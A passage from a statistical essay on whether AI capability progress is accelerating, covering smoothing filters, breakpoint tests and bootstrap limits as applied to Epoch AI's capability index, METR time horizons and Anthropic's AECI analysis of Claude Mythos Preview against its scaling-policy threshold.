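| 1 year | 6 | 2.7 to 7.5 months |
| 6 months | 3 | 1.7 months to no growth at all |

A year of releases is therefore compatible with both a 3-month doubling time and a 7-month one, the pace of the original trend. The table also assumes that the analyst already knows the size of the errors. If the analyst had to estimate it from the six models, the range would be 2.4 to 12 months, even if the estimate were correct.

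Estimates for newer models can have larger errors. METR's original interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans 3.5 doublings, which implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. If all six models in the one-year window were that uncertain, the range would run from 2.2 months to 2 years.

Assuming independent errors probably makes these ranges too wide, because the models take the same tasks and an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change the slope. But METR's version 1.1 interval for the doubling time since 2023, 3.5 to 5.3 months, is slightly wider than the table's two-year row, even though it covers a longer window. The table's ranges therefore aren't obviously too wide.

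Rolling slopes also tend to alternate between too high and too low. A lucky score raises the slope when it is near the end of the window and lowers it later, when it is near the beginning. If each slope is fitted to 12 monthly readings with independent errors, its correlation with the slope eight months later is −0.41. A steady trend can therefore appear to speed up and slow down, and someone who has just noticed a speedup may take the slowdown that follows as proof that progress has stalled.

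### The Hodrick–Prescott filter

Economists have argued about smoothing for decades, mostly over the Hodrick–Prescott (HP) filter, which separates a series into a trend and a cycle. Given data y, it chooses the trend g that minimises

sum of (y(t) − g(t))² + λ × sum of [(g(t) − g(t − 1)) − (g(t − 1) − g(t − 2))]²

The first part penalises the trend's distance from the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. The number λ sets the balance between them. When λ is zero, the trend equals the data, and as λ grows, the trend approaches a straight line.

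With only three readings, the effect is easy to calculate, because the filter divides the change in slope by 1 + 6λ. Scores of 100, 102 and 110 rise by 2 and then by 8. With λ set to 1, the trend is 99.1, 103.7 and 109.1, which rises by 4.6 and then by 5.4. The second gain is four times the first in the raw scores, but less than 20% larger than the first in the trend.

The Hodrick–Prescott filter's smoothing parameter, λ, is usually set to 1,600 for quarterly data. Hodrick (2020), in *An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data*, recalls that he and Edward Prescott considered a 5% deviation from trend moderately large for the US economy, along with a change of an eighth of a percentage point in its quarterly growth rate. The square of the ratio between these two figures is 1,600, but nothing about AI capability suggests that the same ratio would apply.

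Cogley and Nason, in *Effects of the Hodrick-Prescott filter on trend and difference stationary time series*, showed that the filter can generate business cycles from data that contain none. Applied to a random walk, whose changes are pure chance, it leaves a "cycle" with rises and falls that look regular and are partly predictable. Hodrick also cites an older warning that subtracting a straight line from a random walk creates false cycles too, and that their length depends on how long the series is.

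The filter is least reliable at the ends of a series. In the middle, it uses about five years of quarterly data on each side, but at the latest date it can use only data up to that point. With λ at 1,600, the newest reading gets a weight of about 20% in the trend at its own date, compared with about 6% for a reading far from either end. If the newest score is 3 points too high, it raises the end of the trend by about 0.6 points, and most of that error disappears as later data arrive.

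### Hamilton's alternative and the replies

*Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Hamilton, 2018) brought these criticisms together. Changes in US stock prices and consumer spending are very hard to predict from their own past, but after HP filtering, the cycles in both are easy to predict from their own past and from each other. Hamilton attributed this predictability entirely to the filter. When he estimated λ from common economic series instead of assuming it, the values were around 1 or lower, which would make the trend barely differ from the raw data.

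He also showed that hindsight changes the estimated trend. For US stock prices in the 2000s, the ordinary filter produces an almost flat trend, so the boom and the crash appear temporary. When the filter uses only the data available at each date, the trend itself rises and falls, because the data in early 2009 did not yet include the recovery.

Hamilton's alternative forecasts each value from earlier ones. For quarterly data, the analyst regresses each value on a constant and four consecutive values, the latest from two years earlier. The fitted value is the trend, and the forecast error is the cycle. The predictors include no future values, though the coefficients are usually estimated from the whole series.

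Moura (2022) replied in a comment that this method has the same fault Hamilton objected to. On a random walk, the forecast error over h periods is the sum of the last h shocks, so errors j periods apart have a correlation of (h − j)/h, the same formula as for overlapping growth rates. With h at 8 quarters, the predicted correlation from one quarter to the next is 0.875, and Moura found 0.89 for stock prices and 0.90 for consumption. The correlations for the HP cycles were lower, at 0.76 and 0.81. Hamilton's trend also lags the data, so a crash appears in it eight quarters late.

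Hodrick tested the methods on six kinds of artificial data modelled on US output. Hamilton's method did better on simple series such as a random walk, while the HP filter did better when the trend's growth rate changed slowly over time. He concluded that the choice depends on what the analyst already believes about the series. This is awkward for anyone studying AI acceleration, because they are trying to find out whether the growth rate changes.

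Franke, Kukacka and Sacht (2024), in *Is the Hamilton regression filter really superior to Hodrick–Prescott detrending?*, also favoured the HP filter. In one of their examples, a regular cycle with a little noise, the HP estimate had a correlation of 0.96 with the true cycle and Hamilton's had 0.24. Hamilton's estimate had a correlation of 0.83 with the true cycle two years later, so its timing was wrong. But in the noise-free version, the HP filter captured only about three-fifths of the cycle's size. The example also had a smooth trend and a regular cycle, which is the kind of data the HP filter suits best.

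Phillips and Shi (2021), in *Boosting*, defended a modified version of the HP filter. Their method applies the filter, filters what is left over to recover any remaining trend, and repeats until it meets a statistical stopping rule. They proved that, as the series gets longer, this recovers several kinds of trend, including random walks and trends with sudden breaks. In a century of US industrial production data, the boosted filter's trend declined during the 2001 downturn, but the ordinary filter's did not. They also point out that a λ of 1,600 smooths short series too heavily, a problem they found in data for emerging economies with a median length of 52 quarters.

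AI series are much shorter than that. Quarterly data from the start of 2023 to the end of 2026 would contain 16 readings. All of them would be less than five years from both ends of the series, so none would be far enough from the ends for the HP filter to give its most stable results. Hamilton's regression would have only five values to fit with five coefficients, so it would normally fit perfectly and the estimated cycle would be zero, whatever the data were. Phillips and Shi's proof concerns long series and offers little reassurance about 16 points.

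Local regression, another popular way to draw a smooth curve through scattered points, has the same difficulty. It fits a separate line around each date, using the nearest readings. Hodrick notes that any two-sided filter has to weight readings differently near the ends. If each line uses the 11 nearest evenly spaced readings with equal weight, a reading in the middle of the series has a 9% weight in the curve's value at its own date, while the last reading has a 32% weight. Common versions give closer readings more weight, which changes these percentages, but the end of the curve still has readings on only one side. A single high score can therefore cause an upturn there, and the curve may flatten again when the next few models are added.

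## Testing for a breakpoint in a short series

An analyst who suspects that progress changed speed can leave the scores unsmoothed and test directly for a breakpoint, a date at which the slope of the trend changes. The usual model joins two straight lines at an unknown date:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ) + error

Here t is the release date in years and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. If c is zero, the slope does not change. For any given τ, least squares finds the best a, b and c. To find τ, the analyst repeats the fit for many candidate dates and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

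Epoch AI used this method for its December 2025 claim. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 had set a record on the ECI. Epoch AI tried 5,000 candidate dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those 17 models' release dates, and the best was 8 April 2024. Leaving out the earliest and latest dates, which economists call trimming, prevents one or two models from defining a whole segment. But the method then can't test for a bend that begins with the newest model, like the one Anthropic examined for Claude Mythos Preview.

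| | One line | Two joined lines |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, ECI points a year | 10.9 | 8.3, then 15.5 |
| Sum of squared errors | 237 | 138 |
| R² | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The slope ratio is 1.85. A single line accounts for 94% of the variation in the record scores, so the claim of acceleration depends on how to interpret the other 6%.

### From AIC to an F test

The last two rows of the table are scores for comparing models, and lower is better. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, combines the size of the errors with a penalty for complexity:

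AIC = n × ln(sum of squared errors / n) + 2 × number of parameters

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter with ln(n), which is 2.8 for 17 points. Epoch AI counted two parameters for the single line and four for the joined lines (a, b, c and τ). It converted the differences between the two models' scores into an evidence ratio of 13.5 from AIC and a Bayes factor of 5.7 from BIC, both in favour of a break.

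The AIC values also contain enough information for a conventional test. The joined lines paid an extra penalty of 4 and still came out 5.2 lower, so the error term must have fallen by 9.2. With 17 points, the single line's squared errors are exp(9.2/17), or 1.72, times those of the joined lines. The F statistic for one added slope is then

F = (1.72 − 1) × (17 − 3) ≈ 10

The 3 is the number of fitted parameters (a, b and c). It leaves out the breakpoint date, as if Epoch AI had known the date in advance. If that were true, and the errors were independent with equal variance, a straight trend would produce an F at least this large about 7 times in 1,000 (the ordinary p-value, 0.007).

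### Paying for the search

Epoch AI chose 8 April 2024 as the breakpoint after seeing the data, because that date gave the best fit. The best of many candidate dates will look good even when the true trend is straight. Standard theory also can't handle the breakpoint τ. Piepho and Ogutu (2003) explain in *Inference for the break point in segmented regression* that τ doesn't exist if the null hypothesis of no change is true, so it can't be treated like an ordinary parameter.

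The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how the largest test statistic behaves when an analyst searches over a range of dates for a break. The table compares the usual thresholds for one added parameter with the thresholds for a break whose date was found by searching. The latter come from the corrected table in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*.

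| Candidate dates | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 2.71 | 3.84 | 6.63 |
| Middle 70% of the series | 7.12 | 8.68 | 12.16 |
| Middle 80% | 7.58 | 9.11 | 12.59 |
| Middle 90% | 8.13 | 9.71 | 13.17 |

An analyst who searches the middle 80% of a series for a break but keeps the usual threshold of 3.84 would report one in roughly 40% of long series that have none. Epoch AI's F of 10 passes the 5% threshold for such a search (9.11) but not the 1% threshold (12.59). Its p-value is roughly 0.035, about five times the ordinary p-value.

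Davies's approach instead sets an upper limit on the p-value. The more the test statistic varies from one candidate date to the next, the more opportunities the search has had to find a breakpoint by chance. According to RDocumentation, a common R function that applies this approach computes the statistic at 10 evenly spaced dates by default, takes the smallest p-value and corrects it using the statistic's values at all 10 dates. Muggeo notes in *davies.test* that the test is slightly conservative because the result is an upper bound. For Epoch AI's 17 dates and scores, a small-sample bound of this kind is about 0.04.

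The two corrections agree fairly well, which is reassuring because Andrews's table doesn't really fit this case. It is meant for long series and assumes that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout, which a time trend doesn't. The small-sample bound avoids both problems but still assumes independent errors of equal size. Epoch AI's errors are very unequal, with the first five of the 17 records accounting for 78% of the squared error around the two joined lines. Casini and Perron (2018) warn in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that a change in the size of the errors, or strong correlation between them, can severely distort a break test.

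AIC and BIC also do not fully account for the search for the break date, since both counted the date as one ordinary parameter. If it counted as three, the break would still have the lower AIC (47.6 versus 48.8), but the straight line would have the lower BIC (50.4 versus 52.7). The evidence for a bend in these 17 points is therefore moderate, even if the errors are independent.

### A random walk can bend on its own

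A few early shocks can keep a random walk above or below its trend line for a long time, and this misleads ordinary regression. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang regressed a trendless random walk on time. The R² was around 0.44 regardless of the length of the series, and conventional tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend.

AI scores obviously trend upward, so a false bend is a greater danger than a false trend. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (1981) shows that subtracting a straight line from a random walk creates a false cycle about 83% as long as the series. In a four-year series, the cycle would last about 3.3 years, for example going from above the line to below it and back.

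A real acceleration leaves the same pattern, so the pattern in Epoch AI's series fits either explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are about 8 and 4 points above the single line, all five records from February to September 2024 are below it, and six of the seven after that are above it.

Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995), in *Spurious Break*, proved that searching for a break date in a random walk can produce one near the middle of the series even though no break exists. Epoch AI's date is 59% of the way from the first record to the last, but this is only weak evidence that the break is spurious, because a real break could easily be there too. The result does undermine the usual argument that a large improvement in fit must reflect a real break. Using BIC doesn't solve the problem, because Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, found that it selects too many breaks when the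 data are a random walk.

### A real break can look like a random walk

The opposite mistake is just as easy. Take a series with no randomness at all that rises by 2 points a step for four steps and then by 6 points a step for four more. It runs 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, 114, 120, 126, 132. A single line through it leaves these errors:

3.6, 1.6, −0.4, −2.4, −4.4, −2.4, −0.4, 1.6, 3.6

Each error is close to the one before it, as it would be if shocks were permanent. An analyst who didn't consider a break might conclude that the series follows a random walk and that its bend needs no explanation.

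Perron (1989) argued in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* that economists had made this mistake with major US economic series. Standard tests had suggested that most were random walks. When Perron allowed for a one-time change in the level or slope of the trend, most of the series looked stable around that trend. The only shocks with lasting effects were the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil price rise. He treated those two dates as known, but other economists objected that he had picked them after seeing the data, which brings back the search problem.

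Testing for a break requires knowing whether the noise is temporary or permanent, and testing that requires knowing whether there was a break. For AI, both are unknown. When a single line is fitted to Epoch AI's series, the correlation between one record's error and the next is 0.47. A random walk could produce a correlation this low, because fitting a line removes much of the wandering from a short series. For a random walk of 17 evenly spaced points, the expected correlation is only about 0.5.

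### Perron and Yabu's test

Perron and Yabu designed a test that works in either case, in their 2009 paper *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component*. As Casini and Perron describe it, the test has four main steps:

1. Remove the trend and estimate α, the share of each period's deviation that carries over to the next. A random walk has an α of 1. With temporary noise, α is less than 1. The method also corrects the estimate for its tendency to be too low in short series.
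2. If the estimate is within 1/√T of 1, where T is the number of observations, set it to exactly 1.
3. Subtract α times the previous value from each value, and do the same to the trend terms. With an α of 1, the test then compares changes between periods. With an α of 0, it compares the levels themselves.
4. Test for a break at every permitted date and combine the results in an average that gives much more weight to the dates with the strongest evidence.

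These steps make the thresholds nearly the same for temporary and permanent noise, so the analyst doesn't have to decide first which kind the series has. Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor achieve the same thing with a weighted average of two tests, one on the levels and one on the changes. According to Casini and Perron, Perron and Yabu's version is better overall at detecting real breaks.

These tests need longer series than are available in AI research. With 17 observations, 1/√T is 0.24, so the second step sets any estimate of α above 0.76 to 1, which treats the series as a random walk. If α is 0.8, half of a shock fades after about three periods, but the test would treat the shock as permanent. The theory also assumes evenly spaced observations, while model releases can be a week or a year apart.

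The strength of the evidence for a breakpoint depends heavily on the type of noise, as a rough calculation shows. The standing ECI record, measured at the end of each quarter, rose from 109.0 at the end of 2021 to 154.0 at the end of 2025. It rose by an average of 7.8 points a year up to March 2024 and 15.7 points a year after that, close to Epoch AI's figures. If the record is a random walk, the right test compares the 9 quarterly gains before the break with the 7 after it. Those gains ranged from 0 to 9.6 points, and the F statistic for the difference is only 1.5.

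The same data therefore give an F of 10 if the noise is temporary and 1.5 if all of it is permanent. The lower figure is hardly evidence against acceleration, because with gains this uneven, the two speeds would have to differ by nearly 20 points a year to reach the 5% threshold. The test would miss a doubling or even a tripling from 8 points a year. The standing record also stays unchanged for long stretches between jumps, which a random walk with ordinary shocks wouldn't produce. The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases, but four years of records aren't enough to determine where.

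### Where the series begins

Epoch AI's estimate of 8.3 points a year before the break is surprisingly high. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.3 in April 2024, a gain of about 4 points a year over almost all of that period.

The difference comes from three older records: DeepMind's Gopher, Google's GLaM, and Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia. They scored 104.0, 109.0 and 110.0 between December 2021 and January 2022. From Gopher to GPT-3.5, the record rose by 14.6 points in 97 days. A model with only one bend averages this burst with the two slow years that followed.

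| First record in the series | Records | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 14 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 | about 60 |

Dropping three models doubles the slope ratio and makes the evidence for a bend look overwhelming. The underlying problem, which Casini and Perron describe, is that a test for a single break can lose much of its power when the series has two breaks, particularly if the first and last periods are similar. Progress in this series seems to go from fast to slow and back to fast.

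Measurement error could account for a large part of the early burst, since Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110 for Gopher and from 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI also advised caution about ECI estimates from before 2023, and its April follow-up started with GPT-3.5. But choosing the starting point after seeing its effect is another kind of search, and an F of 60 doesn't account for it. The F also doesn't account for the chance that GPT-3.5's score is too high, which would make the next two years look slower than they were.

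Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 changes little. That is believable for the claim that progress sped up, since a speed-up appears with any of these starting points, but it can't hold for the size of the speed-up. If the December series starts with GPT-4, which held the record for almost a year, any break date between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus fits equally well. With only one record before the break, the earlier slope could be almost anything.

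### What the bootstrap assumes

Epoch AI measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on new samples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original data.

| Estimate | Best fit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

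The interval for the break date covers 17 months, from three days after the release of GPT-4 to three weeks before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Although those releases fall outside the interval, it is too unreliable to rule out that they started the faster trend. Casini and Perron note that standard intervals for break dates contain the true date less often than they should when the break is small, while more reliable methods sometimes give an interval as long as the whole series.

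Epoch AI also drew 2,000 samples of 17, with replacement, from the 17 records. The joined lines beat the single line on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. These percentages aren't the probability that the break is real. Each sample contains only about 11 different records on average, and the rest are duplicates, but AIC is still calculated as if there were 17 separate observations. This biases the comparison toward the more complicated curve.

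A more serious problem is that the records are dependent on each other. Each resampled model keeps its own score and date, so every sample follows roughly the same path as the original. If a few random shocks bent that path, nearly all the samples will bend too. The bootstrap shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but not how often a steady process would produce such a path.

The intervals for the slopes and date came from resampling the dataset and finding the record-setters again each time. This rightly includes some uncertainty about which models define the frontier. A given model is missing from about 37% of samples, and when GPT-3.5 is missing, a weaker model takes its place. But the procedure treats each model's published score as exact and refits the trend without re-estimating the index. An error that affects a whole generation of models, for instance through the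 benchmarks they share, would stay in every sample.

### The break in METR's data

Epoch AI's fit to METR's time horizons gives a 40% acceleration in October 2024, two months after the end of Epoch's interval for the ECI break. A common cause is still possible, because a real change could affect different skills at different times, but the dates match only loosely.

A user of the online forum LessWrong analysed METR's data separately. The user fitted one line and then two joined lines to the logarithms of the record-setting horizons, and BIC preferred the joined lines. To see how stable this was, the user removed a random 20% of the models, refitted both curves and repeated this a few thousand times. The joined lines still usually won. The break dates were spread as follows:

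| Percentile of the refits | Break date |
|---|---|
| 5th | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | late February 2024 |
| 50th | late April 2024 |
| 75th | early May 2024 |
| 95th | mid-May 2024 |

The median is close to Epoch AI's date for the ECI but about six months earlier than its date for METR's horizons. The two analyses may have used different sets of models. Even if they did, a gap that large between two fits to the same measure is a good reason not to attach a cause to a particular month.

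The spread is also lopsided. Three-quarters of the refits put the break in or near the period from late February to mid-May 2024, but some put it more than a year earlier. One commenter with years of experience in this kind of regression had predicted that the date would move by several months. Even this spread is probably too narrow, because each refit used 80% of the same set of models. For a well-behaved estimate such as an average, the true standard error is about twice the spread from removing a fifth of the data. Break dates are less well behaved, so the factor of two is only a guide.

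From the fitted lines, the LessWrong user judged that the faster trend began around February or March 2024. That is too early for o1-preview, released that September, to have caused it, and several models without reasoning were also on the faster trend. After a suggestion in the comments, the user fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and took the result as good evidence that reasoning was responsible. Both conclusions depend heavily on the positions of a few models from 2024. BIC was the only formal check on whether the break was real, so Nunes and colleagues' warning about random walks applies here too.

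### A faster slope or a single jump

Two joined lines can't represent a sudden gain, because they have to meet at the breakpoint. If a new training method raised scores once and progress then continued at its old speed, the fit could turn that jump into a lasting change of slope. An analyst can check this by fitting a different model:

score = a + b × t + d × (1 from a chosen date onwards, 0 before) + error

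A model with a constant rate of progress and a single jump also has four parameters, including the date of the jump. The best fit to Epoch AI's 17 records has a rate of 8.8 points a year and a jump of 7.3 points in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1.

| Model | Squared error, all 17 records | Squared error, starting from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two joined lines | 138 | 33 |
| Constant slope with one jump | 147 | 73 |

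A lasting acceleration and a single improvement fit the full set of 17 records almost equally well. The difference in AIC is 1.0, an evidence ratio of only about 1.6 in favour of the acceleration. If the series starts at GPT-3.5, which leaves out the three oldest records, the acceleration fits clearly better. Whether the December data can distinguish the two explanations therefore depends on those three records. The explanations' forecasts move apart by almost 7 points every year.

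Epoch AI's April follow-up fits separate lines that don't have to meet, so they allow for both a jump and a change in slope. They showed a one-time jump for reasoning models and a trend two to three times as fast. In the September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 on the day o1-preview came out, when the line for other models is at 132.6. The jump of about 4.7 points equals four months of progress at the new rate of 14 points a year, or more than nine months at the old rate of 6. Forcing the lines to meet would mix this jump into the slopes.

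Later scores have made a jump without a change in slope much less plausible. From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose by 19.8 points in just under 18 months, or 13.4 points a year. At the jump model's constant 8.8 points a year, it would have risen by 13 points over the same period.

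## Judging a bend caused by the newest model

A break test that trims the end of a series can't be used to test for a bend that begins with the newest model. But a company that has just trained an unusually strong model can't wait a year to find out whether its pace has changed. Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the company's earlier trend.

### Why the last score matters most

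The slope of a least-squares line is a weighted sum of the scores. With release dates t in years, the weight on each score is

(t − mean t) / sum of (t − mean t)²

Scores at the two ends of the period get the most weight, and those near the middle get little. The first score can matter as much as the last, but analysts usually know the first more precisely because more benchmarks suit an older model.

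Suppose capability has been rising by 14 points a year, and the last three models came out three months apart with scores of 150, 153.5 and 161. The first two are on the trend, which would have put the third at 157. The three scores have weights of −2, 0 and 2 in the slope, so the middle score has no effect and each extra point on the last score adds 2 points a year. In the table, the last score varies within a 95% interval of 156 to 166.

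| Last score | Slope of last three models | Slope ratio | Slope of last two models | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 12 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 157 (on trend) | 14 | 1.0 | 14 | 1.0 |
| 161 (as measured) | 22 | 1.6 | 30 | 2.1 |
| 166 | 32 | 2.3 | 50 | 3.6 |

Progress either slowed a little or more than doubled in speed, depending on where the true score lies. In a segment of nine models released three months apart, the last score would have a weight of only 0.27, so a 5-point error would change the slope by 1.3 points a year, compared with 10 in the three-model segment.

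Even an exact score would not be enough to identify the cause of the bend. The 161 could be 4 points too high, could reflect a one-time jump (if the company trained a larger model than usual, for example), or could be the first point on a faster trend. These explanations fit the existing data equally well and differ only in their forecasts.

| Explanation | Score three months later | Score six months later |
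|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 160.5 | 164 |
| One-time jump of 4 points | 164.5 | 168 |
| New trend of 30 points a year | 168.5 | 176 |

After one more release, neighbouring forecasts are 4 points apart, still less than the 5-point margin of error on a single score. It takes longer to tell a jump from an error than to tell either from a doubled pace.

### Anthropic's slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

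Anthropic introduced the AECI, its version of Epoch AI's index (the ECI), in the system card for Mythos Preview. By then, recent models passed almost all the thresholds in Anthropic's older tests of research ability, so those tests could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and fitted the index to one dataset of about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. It warns against comparing the AECI with the public ECI because only a few models and tests connect the public and internal scores.

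To measure acceleration, Anthropic took the best-scoring configuration of each of its models, kept only those that set a record, and fitted two lines. It repeated the fit with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, rather than searching for the best breakpoint. The slope ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

Most of that range comes from the length of the late segment. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, four and a half months before Mythos Preview, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, two months before, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. In the second case, if Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the late slope would have been a third lower and the ratio of late to early slope about 2.9.

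Anthropic acknowledged that its trend line has few points, but argued that the earlier trend had been steady enough to make a meaningful departure detectable. That steadiness is a fair basis for detecting that one model lies off the line, but a much weaker basis for estimating a new slope.

The score is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks in the AECI are too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars for Mythos Preview are large but probably still understate the true error, because each refit leaves out only a fifth of the benchmarks.

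Anthropic also tested the result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It described the slope ratio as relatively stable under these changes, but concluded that the size of the bend varies significantly with the data and method. These descriptions can both be true if the bend's direction is stable but its size is not. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. It kept the mix its staff already tracked, and noted that this mix has its own selection effect.

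Anthropic also tested whether every new model looks like a break on the day it comes out, by refitting the whole index at each past release date with only the data available then. This is a good test because it compares Mythos Preview with earlier models when each of them was the newest. The system card describes the test but doesn't give the slope ratios those earlier models would have produced, so a reader can't tell how unusual a ratio of 1.86 is.

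### From a steeper slope to a cause

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The acceleration has to come from automated research. Hiring more people or buying more computing power could also steepen the AECI, but neither would count toward the threshold.

Anthropic therefore uses the slope mainly to rule out acceleration. It reasons that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't be speeding it up much. This holds only if other sources of progress stay constant. If human researchers are running out of easy improvements, AI could be contributing a great deal while the total pace stays the same. Finding no change in slope also rules out little if the test would usually miss a doubling of the slope.

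For Mythos Preview, the slope did rise, and Anthropic gave four reasons for not attributing a doubling to AI:

1. Staff who worked on the model said in interviews that the identifiable gains came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to support in public, since the details are confidential.
2. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done before the model existed. If AI did cause the bend, the earlier models deserve the credit, and Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in its successors.
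3. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power to test ideas. Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.
4. When Anthropic followed up early reports that the model had made major discoveries on its own, the contributions turned out to be real but smaller, or different from what people had first thought.

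The third reason depends heavily on how large a productivity gain is needed to double the speed of overall progress. Suppose that speed rises with a fixed power of productivity. If doubling it takes a 40-fold gain, a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. But Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would make it about 1.75 times as fast, which implies that a 5.6-fold gain would be enough to double it. The model could therefore be close to the threshold or far from it, depending on which estimate is right.

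The fourfold figure is uncertain. METR (2026) reviewed a different staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. It cited the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

The first two reasons are stronger, but they only support the conclusion that Mythos Preview had not doubled the pace of research by April. They don't show that the higher slope was temporary, and Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the trend would continue.

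### Later models against the old trend

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, which rose about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above that line, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. At that slope, those gaps equal about one month and five months of progress.

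The line in the Mythos Preview analysis also ended at Opus 4.6, but its slope was 15.7. A refit of the index or a different choice of early models could explain the difference. With the same late slope, the lower baseline would make the ratio 15% higher.

Opus 4.7 fits the old trend, but it didn't lower the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and was therefore left out of the frontier series. In the earlier example, if the next model after the one that scored 161 scores 160.5, it is exactly on the old trend. A frontier series leaves it out, so the late slope stays at 22 points a year. A line through all four models has a slope of 15.6, which lowers the slope ratio from 1.6 to 1.1.

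There is a good argument for leaving out Opus 4.7, since it belongs to a smaller family of models. A smaller model on the old trend doesn't show that the larger model's score was wrong, though it is consistent with a one-time jump from a larger model. But if only weaker models follow a record score, that score keeps its full influence on the slope, whether or not it was lucky.

The next system cards added little evidence for the same reason. In May, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and did not cross the acceleration threshold. By then, the cards included internal measures of research speed alongside the AECI.

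### METR's estimate with a year of data

METR's November assessment of Anthropic improved on the April analysis by including a year of models after its October 2025 breakpoint, as well as models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), METR estimated that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since the breakpoint as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

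Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. He argues that unreleased internal models rule out that interpretation, and notes that an earlier Anthropic system card for a Haiku model had put the speed-up at about 1.7.

A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with other trend lines. One version had a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper slope, and another delayed the steeper slope by ten weeks to give the model time to affect research.

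| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April, breakpoint at Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Anthropic, April, breakpoint at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| METR, November, Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| METR, November, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump and a new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The later estimates for Anthropic are much closer together than the two from April, as expected with a longer late segment. Allowing for a jump lowers the ratio but leaves a considerable acceleration. However, dprkay warns that the error bars are very large and that benchmark developers' reactions to new models could make AECI scores tend to fall on straight lines.

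METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method could lower the estimate further than its statistical interval suggests. The ratio was lower, at 1.4, when all developers were included, and METR offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, a problem that had already widened the error bars in April.

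*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. If the overall pace has doubled, an 80% share means that AI alone sped it up by about 1.8 times if the factors add, or 1.7 times if they multiply.

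Both figures are below 2. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, and the same calculation then gives about 1.2 to 2.6. The policy's wording is also open to interpretation, since it mentions doubling only as an example. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

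### Pretraining loss and Google DeepMind's index

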